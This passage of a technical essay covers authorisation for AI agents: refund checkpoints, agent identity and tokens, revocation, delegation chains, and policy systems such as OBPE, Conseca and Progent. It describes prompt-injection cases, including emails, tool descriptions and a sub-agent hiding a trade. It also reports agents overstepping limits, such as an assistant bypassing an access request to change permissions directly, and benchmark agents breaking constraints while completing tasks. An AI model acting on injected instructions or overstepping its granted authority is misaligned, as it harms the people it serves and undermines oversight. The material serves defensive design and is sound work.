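The daily limit is also harder to enforce than the limit on a single refund. The checkpoint can compare a single refund with $100 by looking at the call. For the daily limit, it needs a reliable running total and must handle simultaneous calls correctly, or it could approve two refunds against the same last $100. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule for cumulative limits of this kind, but their published prototype doesn't run it.

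### Why higher accuracy can't replace authorisation

As models keep improving, a shop's agent may come to make very few mistakes. The argument for keeping the limits on the agent even then has four premises.

Accuracy is an average over the cases in a test. If the agent handles 3,000 test refunds without an error, the shop can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar refunds is below about 0.1%. But the shop has learned much less about a kind of message that wasn't in the test.

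No realistic test can show that an agent never fails. Customers can write anything, and the agent also reads order notes, attachments and web pages, so the shop can test only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

Attackers choose messages that they expect to work, so average cases don't represent them. Suppose that each manipulative message has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts, and above 99% after 500. If the success rate falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance, which isn't much of an obstacle when software writes the messages. An attacker who finds a message that works can also send it again. Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, therefore tested Gemini models against a sophisticated adversary who plants instructions in the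 data that the model reads.

The loss from a successful attack depends on what the tool can do. An agent that fails once a year can still pay out $50,000 if nothing limits the amount.

So better accuracy makes a large loss rarer but doesn't make it smaller. Only an agent that never failed would remove the risk, and the shop can't establish that its agent never fails.

The best objection is that more capable models may respect limits better. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the top labs will usually refuse to do what Andrew's agent did. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that the setups that completed more tasks also complied better with their constraints, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 in one harness completed 43.6% of its tasks but satisfied every listed constraint in only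 19.0%, so it completed at least 24.6% of its tasks without meeting every constraint.

Other tests found no such link. Across the 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort that Zhang and colleagues tested, completion rates did not correlate with overstepping rates. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks and had the highest rates of finishing a task while overstepping. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which uses business software tasks, the model that avoided forbidden actions most reliably ranked only 14th overall.

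Training an agent to succeed can make it worse at respecting limits. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares versions of an agent that draws on several accounts, each with its own allowance. The base version profited from breaking the allowances in 15 of 96 attempts, and the version trained only for task success did so in 75. A version with safety training did so in 3, and it did almost as much work as the task-trained one when the rules allowed more. Developers can evidently train agents to respect limits as well as to succeed.

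Even a perfectly accurate agent could still break rules, because accuracy is relative to a task. A perfect agent for Andrew would get him into the class, and it would take the gym's rules into account only if they were part of the task. If the task were "get into the class without breaking any rules", somebody would still have to state the rules and decide who may change them, which is authorisation.

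Millstone and colleagues show that a checkpoint can prevent policy violations without improving the model. They gave agents the same office tasks with and without their checkpoint, keeping the four models and written safety instructions unchanged. Agents exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials without the checkpoint and 0.2% with it. The share of trials in which agents fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Some of the lost work had depended on data or actions that the policy forbade, but a loss that large would make many companies hesitate to use the checkpoint. The researchers also built the product they tested, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

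Authorisation doesn't replace accuracy either. The five wrong refunds a day are all below $100, so they all pass.

### When the rule depends on what the model reports

Permission and correctness are harder to separate under the rule "refund only if the item came back". Suppose the refund tool has an "item_returned" argument that the model fills in. When the model enters "true", the checkpoint permits the refund. The checkpoint has applied the rule correctly, but the permission depends on whether the model is right. If a customer persuades the agent that a missing kettle is in the post room, the checkpoint will still permit the refund.

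A more elaborate permission check doesn't necessarily prevent incorrect calls. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), the software blocks any tool that changes data until a guiding model authorises the call. The agent can't bypass the block by itself, but the guiding model could also be wrong about whether the call's prerequisites have been met.

The usual reply is that facts in a rule must come from a trusted record. The refund tool should have no "item_returned" argument. Instead, the model supplies the order number, and the checkpoint looks up the return in the warehouse's database, where an employee scanned the parcel. This moves the information about the return from the arguments, which the model writes, to the trusted state, which it can't change.

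That record has to be independent of the agent. If the support agent can edit the warehouse database, a scan recorded there is no more reliable than the "true" the agent would have written in the tool call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent usually writes its own log and often records its own approvals, so the log is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules. A gateway that every relevant action has to pass through could provide better evidence.

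The lookup has to cover more than whether the item was returned. Suppose the kettle from order 1182 was returned, but the agent uses that order number to send money to a different customer's card. A checkpoint that only confirms the return will permit this refund. It must also take the amount and the card from the order, and check that nobody has already refunded the kettle.

An accurate copy of a record may still describe something that didn't happen. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes lodging a digital fingerprint of a human approval with an outside party. The fingerprint supports the claim that the approval record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't show that the approver had read the request. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) warns against treating such a fingerprint as proof that an event took place. If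 the record keeper may be compromised, the paper calls for evidence from the other side of the transaction, a way to challenge the record, or an outside assurance with stated limits. In the warehouse, for example, if a customer posts back a brick in the kettle's box and nobody opens it, the scan will still record the item as returned.

Some facts have no trusted record. A shop may promise a refund if a kettle arrives damaged, and the only evidence of damage may be a photo and an email from the customer. The model, a second model or an employee has to judge whether the claim is true, and [methods for checking such facts] can improve that judgement without making it certain.

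The shop can still limit how much depends on the agent's judgement. It might let the agent approve one damage refund of up to $30 per customer per year on its own, and send everything else to a person. The checkpoint can't tell whether the kettle was broken, but it can enforce both limits using the payment ledger.

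## Giving the agent an identity and a limited authority

A limit such as one damage refund per customer per year works only if the checkpoint can identify which agent is calling and on whose behalf. Before the agent makes its first tool call, the shop should therefore list what the agent can reach, give it its own identity, delegate authority for one task, set an expiry, keep the credential away from the model, and rehearse revoking the agent's access.

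### List what the agent can reach

An agent can reach more than its list of tools suggests. The refund agent may have only three tools, but if one of them runs shell commands, the agent can also use any key it finds on the same machine. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that people often leave API keys (secret strings that let a program use an online service) unprotected in configuration files and logs.

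When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, they discovered working credentials and shared access information with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The list should therefore start with the accounts and keys the agent can reach, and record what each one lets the agent read, change or spend.

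Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. Companies usually have a process for employees who join, change roles or leave. But a developer can create an agent in under a minute, and can change or delete it without telling the team that manages access, as PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* points out.

### Choose whose identity the agent uses

The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it log in as its user. The agent then has ambient authority over everything in the user's account, and the logs record its actions as the user's. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who carried out a transaction.

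A shared service account, a login that several programs use, also hides the user. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to change the permissions directly. With a shared administrator account, such an attempt can succeed, and the log won't show who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it.

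The third option is to give the agent its own identity and add a user's identity when it acts for that user. In an interview with Help Net Security, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, bases the choice on whether the agent serves the whole company or a particular person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers, so it runs under its own identity. It can read the queue but change only routing and labels.

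An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so each request carries both identities, and the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. This limit would have stopped the insider who wanted the firewall logs deleted. Thakker also separates proposing a change from applying it, so the agent can prepare a change, but the change still needs the same review as one from a human engineer.

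The choice of identity affects every later step:

| Step | Borrowed user login | Shared service account | Own identity with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the reach | Everything the user can open | Everything that any program on the account needs | What the company grants this agent |
| Identify the caller | Logs show only the user | Logs show only the account | Logs show the agent and the user |
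| Delegate one task | The login covers all the user's work | The account covers many jobs | A token can cover one action |
| Set an expiry | Ending the login interrupts the user | Ending it interrupts other programs | Access can end with the task |
| Protect the credential | The user may paste a password into the chat | Several programs hold the same key | A separate program can attach a short-lived token |
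| Revoke access | Locks the user out too | Stops every program on the account | Stops one agent |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) points out that some agents switch between working independently and acting for a user. The checkpoint must identify which applies to each call, and the agent mustn't be able to choose. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to do something on the engineer's behalf could do it under its own identity.

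### One request through the standards

In Biometric Update's running example, an employee who has a customer review the next day asks her company's assistant for view access to the Acme usage dashboard. Her login identifies her and her message contains her request, but neither defines what the assistant may do for her.

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your calendar. An authorisation server gives the app a token, which the app presents instead of your password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

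The token carries scopes, which are short labels for what its holder may do. A scope such as "access_requests.write" lets the assistant file the employee's request. Because the scope doesn't specify a dashboard or a number of requests, the assistant can also file requests for any other dashboard until the token expires, unless the application applies further rules.

With OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), the assistant can send the authorisation server one token for the employee and another for itself. The server returns a new token with the employee as the subject and the assistant as the actor, so the application can tell the assistant's calls from the employee's. The server can also drop scopes that the task doesn't need.

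The standard leaves the company to decide whether the assistant may act for the employee. It also permits an exchange that names no actor, which produces a token that looks like the employee's own. A company that wants both the employee's and the assistant's names in its logs has to require that the exchange name the assistant as the actor.

The assistant also needs to prove its own identity, which it can do with a workload identity. A workload is a running program, and SPIFFE is a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, can check where and how a program is running before issuing an identity, so the developer doesn't have to store a password in the code. The identity shows that the caller is the company's assistant, but not which employee it is serving or whether a malicious document has redirected it.

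Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) let the assistant ask for a much narrower permission than a scope. The request contains structured fields, which here could specify the action "submit an access request", the dashboard's identifier and the level "view". The standard provides the format, but each application has to define its own request types and enforce them.

These fields can't show whether the employee works on the Acme account or which dashboard she meant. In Biometric Update's workflow, a policy check confirms that she is assigned to Acme, and if two dashboards match, the assistant asks her to choose one. Once she has confirmed the details, the request system accepts one matching submission. If the system's reply gets lost and the assistant tries again, the system returns the original tracking number instead of filing a second request.

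All of this assumes that the assistant uses an API, an interface designed for software. An agent that operates a web browser clicks the same buttons as a person, often in a session where the user is already logged in. South and colleagues warn that such agents bypass API-based authorisation controls entirely. If a company limits the assistant's tokens but also gives it the employee's browser, the assistant is again acting under the employee's login.

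### Set an expiry

Customers of Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, connected it to their business systems through OAuth tokens. Attackers stole these tokens in August 2025. Kolhe (2026) reports in *Identity and Authorization* that the theft compromised more than 700 organisations, and that tokens had stayed active for months after the workflows that used them ended.

A finished workflow needs no access, so those tokens allowed more than the job required, however narrow their scopes. If they had expired with the workflows, they would have been useless to the thieves. Customers who were still using the chatbot needed working tokens, so expiry would have protected them less. They would have needed narrow scopes and some protection against stolen tokens.

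Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. One protection, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a secret key. The program signs a small proof with that key for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. NIST says DPoP can prevent many kinds of token theft from succeeding. DPoP doesn't help if the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can produce valid proofs.

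Short-lived tokens can also give a false sense of security. Software often stores a refresh token beside the access token so that it can get a new access token without asking the user. Thakker calls a refresh token in the same environment "a long-lived secret by another name". A safer way to give the agent more time is to have a service outside the agent renew the token after checking that the task is still open.

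Agents are especially likely to leave old access behind, because some exist for only seconds and people can copy them in large numbers. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists abandoned identities and dormant credentials among the risks, according to Biometric Update. The group also warns about agents that gain new capabilities while their authorisation stays the same. The company should therefore review an agent's access whenever it gets a new tool, even if its existing access hasn't expired.

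### Keep the credential out of the model's context

A model can repeat anything in its context, so an attacker who gets it to follow an instruction may be able to extract a password. The harness can attach credentials outside the model, but an agent with a shell tool may be able to read the harness's files. A proxy, a separate program that forwards the agent's requests, offers better protection.

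Thakker recommends having the proxy verify the agent's identity, obtain a short-lived credential for each call and attach it to the outgoing request. Some services accept only permanent API keys. For those services, he considers a proxy the only way to keep the key from the agent.

But a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is a confused deputy. A hijacked agent doesn't need the key if it can get the proxy to use it. If the proxy uses one credential for every agent, the agents also look identical in the logs of the service behind it. Thakker wants the proxy to have a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of permitted destinations. The proxy should also run on a different machine from the agent.

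Users can defeat all of these protections by typing a password into the chat. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets software ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request credentials and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information, but users can still answer such requests.

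### Agyn, a working example

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that implements several of these steps. When a user sends a message, Agyn starts an instance of the agent for that user and conversation. The instance receives its own certificate, which identifies it whenever it connects to an internal service. The instance can reach only the services that a policy explicitly permits.

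Agyn runs the agent and its tools in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. It puts each secret only in the container that needs it, usually one that runs a tool, and never in the container that drives the model. After a period without activity (five minutes by default), Agyn stops the instance and deletes its network identity.

That time limit depends on inactivity, so a hijacked agent could presumably keep its identity by staying busy. Agyn also saves the agent's workspace and conversation for the next instance. The new instance gets a new certificate, but it could still read a malicious instruction that the old one saved.

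Benkovich and Valkov's design makes a credential leak much less likely, but a compromised model can still misuse a tool that holds a credential. They conclude more strongly that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or access unauthorised services, but they report no attack tests. Both work for the company that makes Agyn, and their comparison with four other platforms finds that only Agyn has all seven features in their table. They acknowledge that Agyn doesn't yet enforce hard spending caps.

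### Rehearse revocation

A company should practise taking away an agent's access before it has to do so in an emergency. Staff could give the agent a long task, revoke its identity halfway through and measure how long each service keeps accepting its calls.

After someone revokes an agent's token, some services will probably keep accepting it for a while, because a service can often verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation server. If tokens last ten minutes, the agent may have ten more minutes of access. Cached decisions and tokens that the agent has passed to other agents can also outlive the revocation.

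Booth and colleagues suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, could help revoke agents' identities. Rehearsing a revocation would show whether every system responds. Even a complete revocation can't retrieve data the agent has already sent elsewhere, which is another reason to limit the agent's authority from the start.

### Why trust gets lost over several hops

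Agents increasingly pass work to other agents. Suppose an employee can approve refunds of up to $50, and she asks her AI assistant to refund a $40 kettle. The assistant passes the job to a billing agent, which serves the whole company and can approve refunds of up to $1,000. The billing agent then calls the payment service.

If a malicious message from the customer gets the assistant to request $900, the payment service receives a valid credential from the billing agent and an amount below that agent's limit, so it pays. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the authorisation company Permit.io, describes this gap, in which the last service often receives only the second agent's credential, without the limits that applied to the original user.

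The billing agent could forward the employee's own token to the payment service. Thakker advises against that because every program that handles the token is another place where it could be stolen.

Token exchange can record the whole chain by listing the earlier actors inside the new token. But the standard requires the recipient to decide whether to allow a request using only the token's main contents and the current actor, so the earlier actors are listed just for information. The payment service could therefore log that the assistant was involved, but the list alone wouldn't enforce the employee's limit.

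Newer proposals attach the limits to the request itself. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification meant to pass the authorisation context along a chain of people and agents and narrow the authority at each step. A Cloud Security Alliance article proposes a signed record of every delegation, showing who authorised whom, when and for what. Permissions can shrink along the chain but not grow. The last agent may take an action only if the employee may take it herself and both she and the assistant have passed on permission for it. The billing agent could then refund at most $50 on her behalf.

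In that proposal, any service can verify the chain offline, which avoids a delay at each hop. But a service that verifies offline may miss a revocation, so the records also need short expiry times.

The reply from another agent can be dangerous too. Kolhe cites a demonstration by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which a sub-agent hid a stock trade inside a routine response. The sub-agent didn't need permission to trade if it could get the agent that had delegated to it to make the trade. A chain of delegation limits the authority an agent passes down, but the text that comes back can still influence an agent with more authority.

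### What NIST has published

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to test how existing identity standards work for agents. Its concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, consists largely of questions, including how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The paper concentrates on companies' own agents and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

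Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says the centre received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured adapting existing standards than replacing them.

SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, proposed giving each agent's environment an identity and a set of capabilities, which would avoid the repeated interactions of ordinary OAuth delegation. An agent that needed more capabilities would send a request to a human or another authorised agent, with enough context to judge it separately. The password manager company 1Password argued that agent identity is several problems, including enrolment and authentication (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026, *NIST and AI agents*).

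In its August post, NIST sided with those who want to build on existing standards. It argued that companies were repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing passwords and granting broad access. One reader commented that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. That is true of any permission system, but narrower permissions still leave an agent fewer ways to cause harm.

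In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. It followed them on 27 October with a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), that sets out ten principles for agent identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions, and the system should keep what the agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try.

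The ten principles cover consumers' agents as well as companies'. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to run laboratory demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example implementations. The centre has published a summary of the responses to its concept paper and now accepts comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

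## Placing the checkpoint and writing its rules

The agent's credential identifies it and sets an outer limit on what it can do. The company still has to decide where to put the checkpoint and what rules it should enforce. A rule has no effect on calls that bypass the checkpoint.

### Five places to stop a call

The shop's refund call goes from the model to the harness, sometimes through a gateway, and then over the network to the payment service. A developer can put a rule at any of these points.

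| Place | Information a rule there can use | What can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation | Any text that persuades the model to ignore the rule |
| Harness | The tool name, all arguments, the user's request and earlier calls | Requests from a program that a shell command started, or from other software with the same credential |
| Gateway | Tool names, arguments, descriptions and replies, for every agent connected to it | Built-in tools, shell commands and direct calls to the service |
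| The resource itself | Every request for that resource, and its own records | Copies of the data elsewhere, and valid requests that don't fit the task |
| Operating system or network | Files, programs, addresses and amounts of data | A harmful request inside a connection that the rules allow |

Writing "never refund more than $100" in the prompt takes almost no effort and often works, but the model that has to enforce the rule is also the one that reads the attacker's email. Microsoft tested agents that relied only on such instructions with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The test was internal, and Microsoft was introducing its own alternative, but the result suggests that a prompt can't replace a checkpoint.

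The harness is the first place where ordinary code can refuse a call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can also write rules that block particular tools, which apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts. The harness has both the user's request and the proposed call, which helps in judging whether they match. Its main weakness is the shell tool, because scripts run through it can contact the payment service directly.

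A gateway usually works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that gives agents a common way to find and use tools. A tool server sends the agent's software a list of tools and carries out the calls it receives. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step that decides whether a given agent may make a given call.

A gateway is a separate program between the agent's software and the tool servers that checks each tool call before it takes effect. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, in public preview as of April 2026, compares each call with written rules and allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also scans tool descriptions before the model reads them, because a malicious server can hide instructions there, and it inspects the tools' replies. Microsoft says that checking a typical set of rules adds less than a millisecond.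 The toolkit judges each call separately, so it can't yet recognise when a series of individually allowed calls is harmful.

One gateway can cover all of a company's agents, but only for traffic that goes through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking tool calls that can run as a proxy or a library. The proxy requires no change to the agent's code but has the same limitation as a gateway, since it misses any tools built into the agent. The library covers those tools too, and a developer can add it to the harness with a few lines of code.

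The payment service receives every refund request, whichever route it took, and has the ledger, so it is the best place for a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid". But it usually has little information about the task. In an example from Millstone and colleagues, an agent has to summarise issues from one engineering project with a credential that can read many. The server would accept a request for any of those projects, not just the one in the task.

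The operating system and the network can catch what a shell script does, since any program needs them to open a file or reach another computer. But very little of what an action means is visible at that level. For example, a $40 refund and a $50,000 refund both appear as short encrypted messages to the same address.

Agents that operate a web browser pose a similar problem, because their actions are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks would make no sense. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. A request can show, for example, that the agent is posting a comment, provided the website's developers have supplied enough information to interpret it.

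### Covering every route

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included complete mediation among eight design principles for secure systems. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents.

The shop can test for complete mediation by asking what would happen if the agent bypassed the gateway. Removing a tool from the list that the model receives isn't enough, because the tool may still accept calls. It is safer to give the payment credential only to the gateway and block connections from the agent's machine to the payment service. A request that bypasses the gateway then either doesn't arrive or arrives without a valid credential.

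Even a gateway that nobody can bypass may recreate the old perimeter. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports a talk by Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu. He objected that relying on a gateway implies that "all the traffic is trusted beyond the gateway", which zero trust tries to avoid. An intruder who got behind the shop's gateway could call the payment service without another check.

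Schwartz wants a policy engine in each service. Li and colleagues note that NIST's guidance on cloud applications, Special Publication 800-207A, similarly emphasises detailed checks between services. This approach creates more work because each engine produces its own log of decisions, and Schwartz acknowledges that people would need help using all that data. The rules in different services can also become inconsistent unless somebody maintains them together.

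The shop has good reason to use both. The gateway can identify the support agent and apply its $100 limit. The payment service can refuse to pay out more than the order was worth, even if somebody has misconfigured the gateway.

### How to write a rule

A checkpoint needs structured information, so ordinary code first maps the tool call to a principal, an action, a resource and arguments. Millstone and colleagues call this code a connector. In policy languages, "principal" usually means whoever makes the request. Here that is the support agent, so the person or company it works for has to go in another field.

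Below is a refund rule in Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon Web Services:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.returned &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.amount <= resource.paid - resource.refunded
};
```

The first part specifies who may do what to which kind of thing. The conditions require a recorded return and a positive refund amount that is at most $100 and no more than what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. The model supplies the order number and the amount, and the connector looks up everything else about the order in the shop's own records.

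Cedar starts from deny, and a call gets through only if a permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. The shop's agent now makes three calls:

1. It asks to refund $40 on order 1182. The warehouse has recorded the kettle's return, the customer paid $40, and nobody has refunded it yet. Every condition holds, so the result is permit.
2. It asks to refund $140 for the returned coat. The return is real and the customer paid that much, but the amount is over $100. No rule matches, so the result is deny.
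3. It asks to refund $50,000 on order 1182. The amount fails both limits, so the result is again deny.

The shop would probably prefer to have somebody review the coat refund. Cedar itself returns only permit or deny, so Millstone and colleagues create a third result, defer, by attaching labels to a rule. The shop can write a second rule for refunds above $100 with the same other conditions, plus labels that name the shift lead as approver and set a time limit of 3,600 seconds. The coat refund then waits up to an hour for the shift lead and is denied if nobody answers. The $50,000 call still matches neither rule, because the order was worth only $40.

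The checkpoint also has to fail closed. If the warehouse database is down, the checkpoint can't confirm the return, so it must refuse the refund. The connector should also reject any argument it doesn't recognise. If the payment provider adds a "currency" argument and the connector passes it through unchecked, the agent could refund 100 Kuwaiti dinars, worth over $300, under a rule meant to cap refunds at $100.

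Software can find some mistakes in the rules. Cedar Analysis can detect rules that conflict, rules that never take effect, and sets of rules that deny everything, but it can't check whether a limit such as $100 is sensible.

### The Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement study

Even a permitted call can return a password or an injected instruction. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which Millstone and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore controls the whole exchange from outside the model.

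The data owner's rules form the owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do, and an agent policy can only narrow it. This works because of how OBPE combines the two. It ranks the possible decisions as deny, defer and permit, and takes the strictest that applies. Now suppose an agent asks for all engineering issues that match a query *q*, up to *n* records. The owner policy permits the call and lets the agent receive a set of fields *F*ₛ. The agent policy adds a condition *t*, that the issue must belong to the agent's team. It also limits the reply to 100 records and allows a set of fields *F*ₐ. The exchange that results is:

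- query: *q* ∧ *t* (both conditions must hold)
- records: min(*n*, 100)
- fields: *F*ₛ ∩ *F*ₐ (only fields in both sets)

Each of these operations can only reduce what the agent gets, and the order of the policies doesn't change the result. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties for their model, assuming the platform identifies the agent correctly and every call and reply passes through the boundary. The proof doesn't help if the owner policy permits too much.

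Before a tool call goes out, OBPE can narrow its query or remove fields that the agent may not change. When the reply comes back, OBPE first drops forbidden records, then removes sensitive fields, and finally masks values such as passwords in the remaining text. This filtering requires a known structure for each reply, which many tools don't declare. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers described their output in a schema.

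A simplified version of OBPE was tested on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work. The test ran 71 tasks three times each in each of 17 combinations of model and setup, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison, which covered part of these trials, gave two Claude models and two GPT-5 models the same six written rules about handling data and switched OBPE on or off.

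A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the backend completed a forbidden action. In the main comparison, the trace failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2% when every trial was weighted equally, but some scenarios contained many more tasks than others. When each scenario was weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

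In the study, the written rules alone cut exact disclosures in the final answer to 3.7%, from 27.5% for agents without them. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, and forbidden actions still went through in 5.5%, down from 8.1%. The rules mostly kept agents from disclosing data they had already read. Having a second model review the answers didn't solve this either. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the answers of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trace failure rate was 58.6%, because the review came after the agent had read the data and acted.

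A checkpoint that only allowed or blocked each call would have been much weaker than the full system. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls on calls and whole records prevented trace failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, masking whole values and restricting writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets inside free text raised it to 100%.

The share of requests fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% with OBPE on, also without equal weighting. This doesn't mean that OBPE would block that much ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks on which the rules should act and expected only five of the 71 to pass through unchanged. They designed ten to end in a denial and two in a deferral, and agents fulfilled none of these twelve with OBPE on. But the rate was only 71.7% even on the 54 tasks that OBPE was supposed to trim and let through.

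Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points with equal weighting. This measure excludes work that an agent finished by exposing protected data, so it could rise while overall completion fell. An AI model judged whether each answer was useful. The gain was 19.1 points when a second model judged the answers, and no human checked either model's judgements.

Four final answers still contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had worked it out from a visible name and the usual format of the company's addresses. In another trial, the agent searched a masked email field and read only the number of matches. It found two for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh", which reveals much of the hidden address. Limits on how precisely or how often an agent can search might help, but the researchers didn't test any.

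The backends were imitations, and one had a fault that mishandled queries in 116 trials of the main comparison. Leaving those trials out changed the equally weighted reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. A bigger problem for the shop is that the study provides much less evidence about changing data than about reading it. The tests never used two of the write controls, including one that lowers a number to a permitted maximum. The prototype, which the Redpanda Data researchers simplified from their company's production system, can hold a call for approval but can't resume it afterwards.

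### Who writes the rules

An administrator can write the shop's refund rule once and use it for months, because every refund follows the same policy. A general assistant's tasks can change from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it with a phone app, whose developer knows in advance what the app does and can request permissions to match. The permissions an agent needs depend on what the user has just typed. For "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the only GitLab access the agent needs is to open that issue and write in the comment box.

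*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and context that the developer trusts, such as usernames and email addresses. It never reads the contents of an email, so an attacker can't use an email to influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on every action.

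In their example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to the urgent ones. The generated policy lets the agent send email from Alice's account to addresses at work.com if the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deleting email and gives a written reason for each rule. The policy is much narrower than Alice's permissions. But it doesn't restrict the body of the message, so a hijacked agent could still send confidential text to a colleague.

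Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented office tasks. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With a fixed policy that forbade all changes it completed none, and with one that forbade only deletion it completed 12.2. With Conseca it completed 12.0, and it resisted a planted email asking it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, which it had not done under the no-deletion policy. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small, but it shows how a fixed rule can be too strict for one task and too loose for another.

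Conseca has trouble when the task depends on something the policy model can't read. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the model has to write the rules without seeing the email.

Progent deals with this by letting the policy change during the task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so a model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, "alice", and the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. Finally, one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to eve@evil.com.

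A program called an SMT solver, which can settle certain logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. Progent automatically accepts a new policy *P*′ only if it allows no calls that the current policy *P* doesn't. In symbols, this is *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows. Limiting Slack messages to "alice" passes this test, but adding the reading and Slack tools needs approval because it allows new calls. If the injected email fools the model into proposing a tool for sending email, that also needs approval, and the approver can refuse it.

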